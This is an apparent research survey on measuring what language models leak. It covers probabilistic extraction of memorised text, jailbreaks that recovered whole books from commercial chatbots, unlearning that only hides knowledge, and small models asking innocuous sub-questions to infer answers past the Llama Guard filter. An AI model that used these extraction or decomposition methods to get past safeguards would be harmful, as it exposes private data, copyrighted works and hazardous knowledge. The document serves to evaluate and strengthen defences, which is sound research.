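### Counting the tries needed to extract a text

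Language models can output their training text directly, so an adversary doesn't have to work backwards from the weights. Researchers call this extraction. The usual test, much like the one for VaultGemma, prompts the model with 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. During the test, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage gets a single yes-or-no result.

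Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random and that an adversary can try many times. Let p_z be the probability that one try produces the exact text. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n tries would produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. This requires

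n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If p_z is 1%, for example, an adversary needs 69 tries for a 50% chance of success and 230 for a 90% chance. The evaluator can calculate p_z without running those tries by multiplying together the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the true text. If the text has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, p_z is about 0.5%.

The usual test can miss a text that is easy to extract. In one passage, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at the first 36 positions but second at the 37th. The test uses only the top-ranked token, so it recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model would produce the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an adversary would have a better than 90% chance of getting it within 14 tries.

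Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues measured how the number of tries affects extraction, using 10,000 Enron emails that were in the training data of several open models. The usual test extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, but with enough tries an adversary could extract up to 9.04%. The test can also overstate the risk when tries are limited. If the adversary needed a 99.9% chance of success for each email, reaching the same 1.3% would take about 170 tries.

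The measure also reversed the ranking of two models. The usual test extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B. When the researchers allowed both models the same number of tries and required the same probability of success, GPT-Neo had more extractable emails at every setting.

With enough tries, a model might produce a text by chance without having trained on it. To check, the researchers repeated the test on emails outside the training data. Even with 500,000 tries, only 0.3% of these emails met the 90% standard, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

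*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right.

### Training documents that are almost impossible to extract

In their 2025 study of membership inference, Hayes and colleagues found no link between how confidently a training document is identified and how easily it can be extracted. LiRA's 1,000 most confident picks included 713 real training documents, and an adversary would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

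The paper gives the negative logarithm of that document's probability as about 5. This matches 230,000 tries only if the logarithm is base 10, which makes the probability one in 100,000. If it is a natural logarithm, the probability is about 0.7% and roughly 340 tries would be enough. In that case the reported number of tries is wrong, and the finding is much less reassuring.

Membership inference and extraction can give different results because membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is afterwards. Suppose training raises the probability of a passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. This ten-billion-fold increase could be strong evidence of membership, but nobody would ever see the model produce the passage.

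These models only continue text and have no refusal training, so their refusal rate would be about 0%. Someone relying on that rate would wrongly conclude that an adversary could easily obtain all 713 documents.

### Whole books in open-weight models

An average extraction rate can hide a severe leak of one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the collection's passages on average, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

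They found this by testing overlapping passages throughout each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable passage. The table shows coverage when a passage counts as extractable if one try has at least a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of success.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
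|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

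All three models were trained on both books. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta, which makes the Llama models. These results give him little evidence that the models can reproduce his novel, but they would give J. K. Rowling a great deal of evidence for hers.

The evaluator supplies the 50 tokens before each passage, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that someone without the book could obtain its text. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

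They also checked that the method didn't count chance matches as memorization. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, the only passages they could extract were the copyright notice and popular quotations. Every other passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold for extraction. Phi 4 hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, and they could extract only widely copied quotations from it, such as verses from the King James Bible. An extractable passage is therefore strong evidence that a model trained on those words, but not that it trained on a particular book containing them.

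These models also have no refusal training, so a refusal test would give the same result for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*.

### Whole books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests and filter their outputs, which might prevent this kind of copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The study counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

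| Model | Response to a direct request to continue the text | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues recovered the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the least from GPT-4.1, yet a refusal test would have passed both and failed the other two models. They needed 258 jailbreak attempts to get past Claude's refusal, so the attack success rate over those attempts was about 0.4%, but the one success let them extract nearly the entire book.

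Refusals did limit the damage for GPT-4.1. It took 5,179 attempts to get started, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues don't claim these figures rank the models' overall risk. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings chosen separately for each model, and most of their other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. By late November 2025, Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat service.

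Someone who extracts *Harry Potter* from a model could have got the same text from a library, so the harm is mainly to the copyright holder. Famous books are useful for measuring extraction because an evaluator can check every word. A safeguard that fails to withhold a novel might also fail to withhold a private document the model has memorised equally well, although few private documents appear as often in training data.

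Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether fine-tuning would expose text that safeguards normally hide. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a plausible task for a writing assistant. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including verbatim passages of over 460 words. The prompts described the plot but contained none of the book's text.

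Fine-tuning models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make them reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had much less effect. The models must have memorised the books before the fine-tuning, since they could not have learned other authors' exact words from Murakami's novels. A refusal test on the original models would have shown only that the safeguards usually stopped them from outputting this text.

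### Filters that block exact copies

A developer can also compare a model's output with its training data and block any match. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a strict filter of this kind for GPT-Neo, an early open model. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears at least ten times in the training data. If so, the model must choose another.

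The filter would score perfectly on a count of these exact sequences. But sometimes the model changed only a word, a space or a punctuation mark each time the filter intervened, and a person would still recognise the output as a copy of the memorised text.

The filter reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. On average, the output was much less similar to the training text, even for passages that appeared there many times.

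Ippolito and colleagues also estimated how much copied text an exact-match test misses. Without the filter, they found up to twice as many near copies as exact copies. The true figure is uncertain because they used an automatic similarity score, and a person might not consider every match a copy.

GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers, had a similar filter at the time. When given the opening of a well-known piece of code, Copilot stopped before completing it. A refusal test that used this request would have recorded a success, but Copilot supplied the same code when the request used a different style of formatting or variable names.

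### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. Developers usually check the result by asking the model questions about the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this check can't distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that is only harder to reach.

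They define complete removal using mutual information. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This is close to Shannon's perfect secrecy, with the weights in place of the ciphertext.

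Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for hidden knowledge as follows:

1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 questions.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining on the other facts shouldn't teach the model the held-out ones, because they are unrelated. If the model can answer questions about the held-out facts again, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

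Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, another disrupts its internal processing of harmful topics, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They considered only models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. After retraining, these models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text.

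A model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess answers to multiple-choice questions. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, guessing would give a score of about 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. The 88% rate is far above that, so most of the knowledge had survived.

A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence, since another attack might recover more. The results also suggest that facts are easier to unlearn if the model learned them in a short, separate round of fine-tuning. Researchers who add invented facts to a model and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well a method would work on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

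A refusal test would be especially misleading for unlearning. A model that answers wrongly hasn't refused, so successful unlearning could look like a failed safeguard. An attack success rate with an accurate grader would have the opposite problem, because a model that still contained the knowledge but didn't output it would score well.

Two years later, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, raises the same concern. It notes that methods that change a model's weights rely on question-and-answer tests to show what knowledge remains. Methods that filter the input or adjust the model's processing as it answers may suppress the output while leaving the knowledge in place.

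### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model can't memorise a document it never trains on. In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data and retrain, because the datasets are so large. Developers have since tried filtering the data before training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering training data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, but if its training data was filtered, they would have to teach it the missing material. An adversary may need only a few related facts to recover knowledge hidden in a model, but needs the relevant documents or expertise if the model never learned the subject.

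Filtering is harder when a dangerous ability depends on useful ones. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot recently tried filtering by removing hacking material from the training data before it released the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could lead to much more hacking.

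Moonshot says it reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model rivals the top American models at programming. Hacking depends partly on general programming skill, so removing the hacking material probably left some of the ability in place. An adversary who downloads the weights could also try to restore the lost ability by retraining the model on hacking material.

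A refusal test could easily miss this kind of reduction, because removing hacking material doesn't teach a model to refuse. The filtered model might attempt just as many hacking tasks as before but fail at more of them, leaving its refusal rate unchanged. Refusal training could have raised the refusal rate substantially without removing any of the ability, and anyone with the weights could then have tried to undo the training.

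## Scoring how far answers move an attacker's belief

A model trained without weapons material can still answer questions about ordinary chemistry and biology, and an adversary may be able to work out a dangerous answer from those facts. If each fact is harmless on its own, the model has no reason to refuse and a grader has nothing to flag, so the usual percentages can look excellent even when the adversary succeeds. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al.) makes the fullest case against scoring safeguards by those percentages and proposes measuring how far a model's answers raise an adversary's belief in a forbidden answer.

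### Why no filter can block every harmful text

A year earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had argued in *LLM Censorship* that developers were treating a security problem as a machine-learning problem. The paper uses "censorship" for any method of restricting a model's inputs or outputs. Syntactic censorship checks the text itself, for example against a list of banned words. Semantic censorship checks what the text means, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime, usually with a second language model as the judge.

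They give two reasons why semantic censorship can't be perfect. One is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general method for telling from a program's code whether it will behave in a forbidden way. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

The other reason holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to encrypt a harmful answer. Anyone who can decode the result gets the same harmful content, but the encrypted text looks like random letters. Almost any text can be decoded into a forbidden one with some code, and the developer doesn't know which codes the user has. A filter that blocked every text a user could decode into something forbidden would have to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, but real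 models often make mistakes on such tasks.

An adversary may not need a code. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that also appear in ordinary software. A user who knows how the parts fit together could ask for them in separate conversations, and a filter that classified each reply correctly would allow them all. The researchers recommend established security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

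These are worst-case arguments. A filter that stops most adversaries is still worth having, and an evaluator needs a measurement to find out how much gets past it.

### Two kinds of adversary

The 2024 paper defines two kinds of adversary by what counts as success. A security adversary succeeds if a reply belongs to a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and the model is secure if no input produces such a reply. Jailbreaks and prompt injection both fit this definition. In prompt injection, an adversary tries to make the model carry out a task by hiding instructions in text it will read.

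An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, q. The adversary starts with a prior, p(a|q), for each possible answer a. After a limited number of queries, the adversary has a history h of replies and a posterior, p(a|h,q). The score adds up the following quantity over the set A of forbidden answers:

s(q, h) = Σ p(a|h,q) × log( p(a|h,q) / p(a|q) )

If a question has a single right answer, the sum has one term, which Glukhov and colleagues call impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

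IIL = posterior × log(posterior / prior)

The paper notes that privacy researchers have long studied inferential adversaries, for example in membership inference, and compares today's filters to the old practice of deleting names from data.

The security adversary is still the right model for outputs that are harmful in themselves. A threatening message, for example, harms the person who receives it, whatever the sender already knew.

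### Choosing the formula

Glukhov and colleagues considered three simpler measures. The table compares two of them with IIL. It uses natural logarithms, so the results are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Belief in the right answer | Effect on the adversary's chosen answer | Log ratio | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | Wrong to right | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% to 0.9% | Still wrong | 2.20 | 0.02 |
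| 30% to 90% | Possibly none | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 25% to 3.3% | From a guess to wrong | −2.01 | −0.07 |

Accuracy can miss the gain in the third row. The log ratio, log(posterior / prior), captures that gain but gives the first two rows the same score, even though an adversary who ends at 90% can act on the answer and one who ends at 0.9% still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the log ratio by the posterior makes the score at 90% 100 times the score at 0.9%.

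They rejected mutual information because it counts growing confidence in any answer, including a harmless or wrong one. The last row shows the earlier case in which the model misled an adversary into being 90% sure of a wrong option. Summing posterior × log(posterior / prior) over all four options gives 0.95 nats, which looks like a serious leak, while IIL is slightly negative.

Weighting by the posterior makes most sense for an adversary who has only one try. Suppose a secret is one of a million codes, and a model's answers raise the probability of the right one from one in a million to 1%. The log ratio is 9.2 nats, but IIL is only 0.09. Someone who can test a hundred codes may now have a good chance of finding the right one. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes a more flexible approach. The evaluator specifies a gain function, which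 defines how much each action is worth to the adversary for each possible secret. For example, it might reward only an exact guess, or any correct guess within several tries.

### A small model questions a larger one

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A small language model acted as the adversary, asking a larger model innocuous sub-questions and using the replies to choose an answer. For comparison, the small model used PAIR, a standard jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to another.

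The larger model was Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama Guard 3 filtering both questions and replies. Each attack allowed about six queries. The researchers read the small model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave the answer options and skipped questions where it was already nearly certain. The table shows average IIL, with standard errors in brackets. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two attacks were equally effective.

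| Small model | Subject | Sub-questions | Jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 (0.22) | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.32 (0.12) | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 (0.09) | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.04) | 0.0004 |

The sub-questions leaked more information in all four comparisons, although the gap for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithms. If they are natural, an adversary whose belief started at 25% would score 0.95 by reaching about 81% and 0.43 by reaching about 55%.

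The sub-questions also set off the filters less often. On biology, Mistral triggered 0.34 flags per attack with sub-questions and 1.15 with the jailbreak. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.03 and 0.13.

Llama Guard, the filter, withheld any reply it flagged, so the small model read only replies that had passed. An evaluator who also used Llama Guard as the grader would have recorded an attack success rate of zero for both attacks and concluded that the safeguard worked.

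The version that Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 includes a larger experiment. It covers 744 questions, some of them on computer security, and uses four target models and three small models. The sub-questions again leaked more than the jailbreak with every target model. On one biology question, the sub-questions raised a small model's belief in the right answer from 10% to 98.5%, an IIL of 2.25 nats. The jailbreak raised it to 80%, or 1.66 nats.

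### Confidence without knowledge

Unlike the log ratio, IIL can give a positive average score to an adversary that has learned nothing. Suppose a small model starts at 25% on each of four options, then picks one at random and becomes 99% sure of it. A quarter of the time it picks the right option and scores 1.36 nats, and the rest of the time it picks a wrong one and scores about −0.01. The average is 0.33 nats, which is higher than three of the jailbreak's four scores in the table.

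This happens because the log ratio is multiplied by the posterior for the right answer. When the adversary is confidently wrong, that posterior is close to zero, so the penalty almost disappears. The log ratio alone would average −2.9 nats in the same example, showing that the adversary's confidence is unfounded.

A small model might well become more confident just because it has been given several paragraphs of relevant-looking text. In the 2025 version, Glukhov and colleagues applied an unlearning method to Llama 3.1 70B that cut its accuracy on WMDP from 66.0% to 37.5%, yet the sub-question attack remained effective against the unlearned model. The harmless facts that survived unlearning may have been enough to infer the answers, but part of the score may never have depended on the larger model's knowledge. Having the small model answer its own sub-questions would help separate these explanations.

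The researchers also report the share of initially wrong answers that became right after the attack. This shows that the small models changed their answers and didn't just grow more confident in them. But it leaves out right answers that became wrong, and random switching would also correct some wrong answers. Reporting the average log ratio beside IIL would be a simple improvement, since the log ratio heavily penalises confident mistakes.

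The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than either score alone. Both attacks used the same small models on the same questions, so general overconfidence in the models would raise both scores. It would distort the comparison only if one attack caused more overconfidence than the other.

### The choice of adversary

In biology, IIL was 0.95 when Mistral 7B was the attacker and 0.59 when Llama 3.1 8B attacked the same model behind the same filter. IIL therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, so a developer can't report it as a property of the target alone.

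The adversary's prior limits the score. An adversary who starts with 25% confidence in the correct answer can score at most 1.39 nats, while one who starts with 90% can score at most 0.11. A developer could therefore get a reassuringly low score by testing with an adversary that already knows most of the answers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in priors and abilities make it hard to compare small models by their scores.

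A developer could also get a low score by choosing an adversary that asks bad questions. Many attacks in the 2025 version failed because the small model left out information the larger one needed to answer. A better adversary might have learned much more from the same target.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) shows how much measured leakage can depend on the adversary. The study gave seven language models a secret and asked them to write something unrelated, and a guesser then tried to identify the secret from the text. When the models had instructions to avoid anything associated with the secret, the guesser usually did worse than chance. The avoidance itself left information in the text, and a guesser who knew about it recovered part of that information. With the first guesser, IIL would have been close to zero or negative, and a developer might have concluded that nothing leaked.

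For this reason, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which measures what an adversary can infer from harmless replies, treats its results as a lower bound. Its adversary sees only the text, and one with access to the model's internals might extract more. An IIL score is a lower bound in this sense only if the adversary's confidence is justified.

Attack success rates also depend on the attacker, so this dependence is no reason to prefer them. An evaluator can reduce it by testing several adversaries with different priors and reporting the highest score, along with how often each adversary's confident answers were right. A limit that held for every adversary would be stronger, but the developer would have to restrict the total amount the model reveals.

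### A jailbreak at a disadvantage

The jailbreak had a harder task than the sub-questions. It had to get the larger model to answer the multiple-choice question itself, and the researchers had selected every question because the filter flagged it. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this conflict with the filter partly explains the jailbreak's lower scores. They also note that the sub-question attack could gain something from every reply, while the jailbreak depended on getting one clear answer.

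This disadvantage weakens any claim that sub-questions are the stronger attack in general, but not the finding that information got past the filter, since a real adversary is free to choose the easier route. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 50 harder biology questions and scored accuracy instead of belief. Against GPT-5, sub-questions led to 45.3% correct answers, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak did better, with 88.7% correct compared with 79.3% for sub-questions.

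The GPT-5 result also reduces the worry about empty confidence. The small model alone was close to random guessing on these questions. Greater confidence would not have raised its accuracy, so the improvement must have come from information in GPT-5's replies.

### Quiz answers as a stand-in for harm

IIL requires a question with a known right answer and an adversary whose probabilities the evaluator can read. Multiple-choice questions meet both conditions, but they poorly represent what a dangerous adversary wants. A real adversary doesn't start with four options that are certain to include the right one. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a plan.

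The WMDP questions may not be very dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues say that experts did not consider the questions and answers explicitly dangerous, but justify using them by arguing that safety filters may apply a stricter standard. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an adversary using either model could usually have asked directly. The experiment is good evidence that people can infer withheld answers from permitted ones, but weak evidence of how much those answers would help anyone build a weapon.

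The proxy lets researchers publish the method and check the results without spreading dangerous instructions. In principle, the general definition also covers open-ended questions by adding up the score over every forbidden answer, but nobody could list every text that would count as working instructions or measure the probability an adversary assigns to each.

Other researchers have therefore scored the finished task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that complies with them could together produce hacking scripts and manipulative tweets far more often than either alone. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) graded whole answers to dangerous chemistry tasks and found that training an open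 model on a safeguarded model's harmless replies closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one.

Belief scores are better suited to private facts, where the right answer is definite and learning it is the harm. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) tests an AI agent that handles a patient's insurance claim. An adversary talks to the agent for up to 100 turns and tries to infer the patient's mental health condition, while the evaluator tracks how strongly the adversary believes in the correct one. In conversations where the adversary never guessed correctly, the average change in belief was mostly negative, but some single turns raised its belief in the correct condition by up to about 0.9, which neither the final guess nor the average would show.

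### Inference in later work

Since 2024, researchers have adopted the inferential adversary more readily than the IIL formula. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies an adversary who collects fragments from several AI agents, none of which can see everything the adversary has learned. It counts a leak once the adversary has enough fragments to infer the sensitive fact. This still measures inference, but the result is again yes or no, so a defence that leaves the adversary one fragment short scores the same as one that reveals nothing.

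Training provides the best evidence that measuring what an opponent can infer catches leaks that a check of each reply misses. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to protect the private information of the people they represent. During training, a judge penalises the agent for whatever an opponent model can infer from its replies. In a second version, the judge instead compared each reply with a list of protected facts. Leakage in later tests was 41.63% with this simpler judge, compared with 19.04% in the first version, and the agent was also less useful. The simpler judge could penalise only direct disclosures, so the agent learned to avoid those but kept giving hints.

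An information-theoretic score can still describe a security adversary. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses mutual information to estimate how much each reply reveals about a target the attacker cares about. When the attacker wants a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the target is the secret text, but for jailbreaks it is whether OpenAI's Moderation classifier flags the reply as harmful. A high jailbreak score therefore means that the replies reveal a lot about whether the attack is working, even if they contain nothing dangerous that the adversary didn't already know. The classifier also missed most of the real successes in Wan and colleagues' test of graders.

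## Bounding what leaks over many queries

A leakage score describes only the adversaries an evaluator tried. Differential privacy limits what any adversary can learn about a single training record, and Glukhov and colleagues looked for a similar guarantee for a model's answers. They call it information censorship.

### A cap on expected leakage

The guarantee concerns expected leakage, which is impermissible information leakage averaged over all the replies the model might give. A safeguard is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if, for a given forbidden question,

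sup (expected leakage from k queries) ≤ ε

The "sup" (supremum) is the worst case over every set of k queries and every prior in a collection the developer chooses. Epsilon is an amount of information about the forbidden answer, so it isn't comparable with the epsilon of differential privacy.

Nobody could check every combination of k queries. Glukhov and colleagues therefore give a composition theorem, which starts from a limit of ε on each query and says that k queries leak at most

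kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ

The term Dⱼ measures how strongly reply j depends on the earlier replies once the right answer is fixed. If the replies are independent given the answer, these terms are zero and the leakage of k queries is at most k times the limit for one query. The safeguard can't adjust to what it has already revealed, because an adversary can start a new conversation for each query.

The dependence terms matter most when individually harmless replies combine to reveal the answer. Suppose the forbidden answer is a single digit. One reply gives a random digit, and another gives the last digit of the sum of that random digit and the answer. The two replies together reveal the answer, though each alone reveals nothing, so ε is zero and D₂ accounts for the whole leak of 2.3 nats. A developer who assumed independence would report kε, which is zero here, and miss the kind of attack the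 theory was meant to cover.

The 2024 proof also has a gap. One step counts only the forbidden answers, but it is valid in general only if it counts all possible answers. Suppose an adversary is 90% sure of the forbidden answer, and the model confirms a correct guess half the time and otherwise says nothing. The expected leakage is 0.0045 nats after one query and 0.0121 after two, more than double, even though the replies are independent given the answer. A developer can avoid this by capping mutual information over all the answers. For an adversary who updates beliefs correctly, mutual information is at least as large as expected leakage, and it obeys the composition rule.

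### Answering at random

To show that a safeguard could meet such a cap, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The model's answer reaches the user with probability t, and otherwise the user gets a safe reply such as an empty string. If L is the most that one unrestricted answer can leak, in expectation, the safeguard sets

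t = ε / L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε.

Suppose one answer can leak 1.5 nats, which is what an adversary gains by going from 22% confidence to certainty. The developer allows 0.3 nats over ten queries and assumes the dependence terms are zero. Each query may then leak 0.03 nats, so t is 0.03 / 1.5, or 2%.

The safeguard withholds 98% of answers, but the adversary's chance of getting at least one full answer in ten tries is

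1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The guarantee still holds, because an 18% chance of learning 1.5 nats averages about 0.27 nats. But any one adversary learns either the full answer or nothing. If 1,000 adversaries each made ten queries, about 180 of them would get the full answer. One adversary making ten queries from each of ten accounts would have an 87% chance of getting it.

A developer could make repeated questions less useful to an adversary by deciding once whether to answer a question and keeping to that decision. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) gives some evidence for this from a related problem, in which firms disguise their prices and costs before sending them to a language model. Over 16 queries about the same numbers, an adversary recovered more and more when the firm drew a new random disguise each time, but only about as much as from a single query when the firm reused one disguise. A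 chatbot would also have to recognise reworded versions of a question, which is much harder.

The mechanism assumes that the safe reply reveals nothing. An empty string meets this condition if the safeguard withholds answers at random, but a helpful-sounding alternative may not. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but an adversary recovered every two-digit secret in the test from two of the models' harmless replies.

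### The cost to other users

If safe replies are useless to honest users, randomised response reduces the model's average usefulness to t times its original level. In the example, a medical researcher would get an answer 2% of the time.

A cleverer safeguard might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit for every safeguard that meets the cap on a single query. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three quantities:

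- the leakage allowance, ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the forbidden answer were known
- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the adversary's question

Suppose a doctor's question has eight equally likely answers, or three bits of uncertainty. If the forbidden fact would settle the question, the second quantity is zero, and the doctor can learn little more than the adversary is allowed to learn, unless the reply also supports a permitted answer. If the forbidden fact is unrelated to the question, the second quantity is the full three bits and the limit has no effect.

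The theorem therefore implies a loss of usefulness for people whose legitimate questions overlap with dangerous ones, such as vaccine researchers and security engineers, but not that a safe model must be useless in general. Better filters can't remove this loss while the cap stays in place.

### Who could calculate the worst case?

To set t, the developer needs L, the largest leak that any single query could cause. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the largest leak becomes harder as the number of queries grows, but it is already hard for a single query, because the query can be any text.

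L also depends on which adversaries the developer includes. An adversary who starts at 1% and reaches certainty gains 4.6 nats, compared with 1.5 for one who starts at 22%. If the developer adds the less informed adversary to the collection, t falls from 2% to about 0.65% for everyone.

Testing can't supply a safe value of L either, because the strongest attack found so far gives only a lower bound on L. If the real maximum were 3 nats and the developer had used 1.5, ten queries could leak 0.6 nats, twice the allowance. DP-SGD avoids this problem by clipping each record's gradient, so the record's largest possible influence is known before training starts, but nobody has an equivalent way to limit the information in a paragraph about chemistry.

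An analyst can calculate leakage exactly for small systems whose behaviour can be written out as a table of probabilities. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes how to find an adversary's best sequence of queries by working backwards from the last one. This approach soon becomes impractical as systems grow. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) compares three scenarios for a system built from components. In two of them, it lists the whole system's leakage as infeasible to compute, although an analyst could calculate or approximate each component's leakage. A chatbot is far larger than the systems this research considers.

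### A leakage budget that works

A guarantee is more practical when the secret is a particular document. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a small model on a user's device that reads a private file and gets help from a larger model in the cloud. The adversary is the cloud provider, which sees the user's question but not the file.

In one common arrangement, a small model on the device drafts a few words at a time and a large model in the cloud corrects them. Yuan, Du and colleagues tested this arrangement by hiding a six-digit code in a file. In 5 of 48 sessions, the device sent all six digits to the cloud in drafts that the large model then rejected. The code never appeared in an answer, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would have found no leak.

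Their own system, ADLER, works as follows:

1. The cloud model suggests probabilities for the next token without seeing the file.
2. The device adjusts those probabilities using the file and picks a token.
3. A ledger on the device charges for the adjustment, in nats, according to how far the new probabilities are from the ones the device would have used without the file.
4. When the budget for an answer runs out, the device stops using the file to adjust the probabilities.

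The device sends the cloud only the answer so far, not the rejected drafts. It knows both sets of probabilities, so it can enforce the limit without searching for the worst adversary. With a budget of β nats, the mutual information between the file and everything the cloud receives is at most β, whatever the provider believed beforehand. Budgets add up, so n answers about the same file can reveal at most nβ nats.

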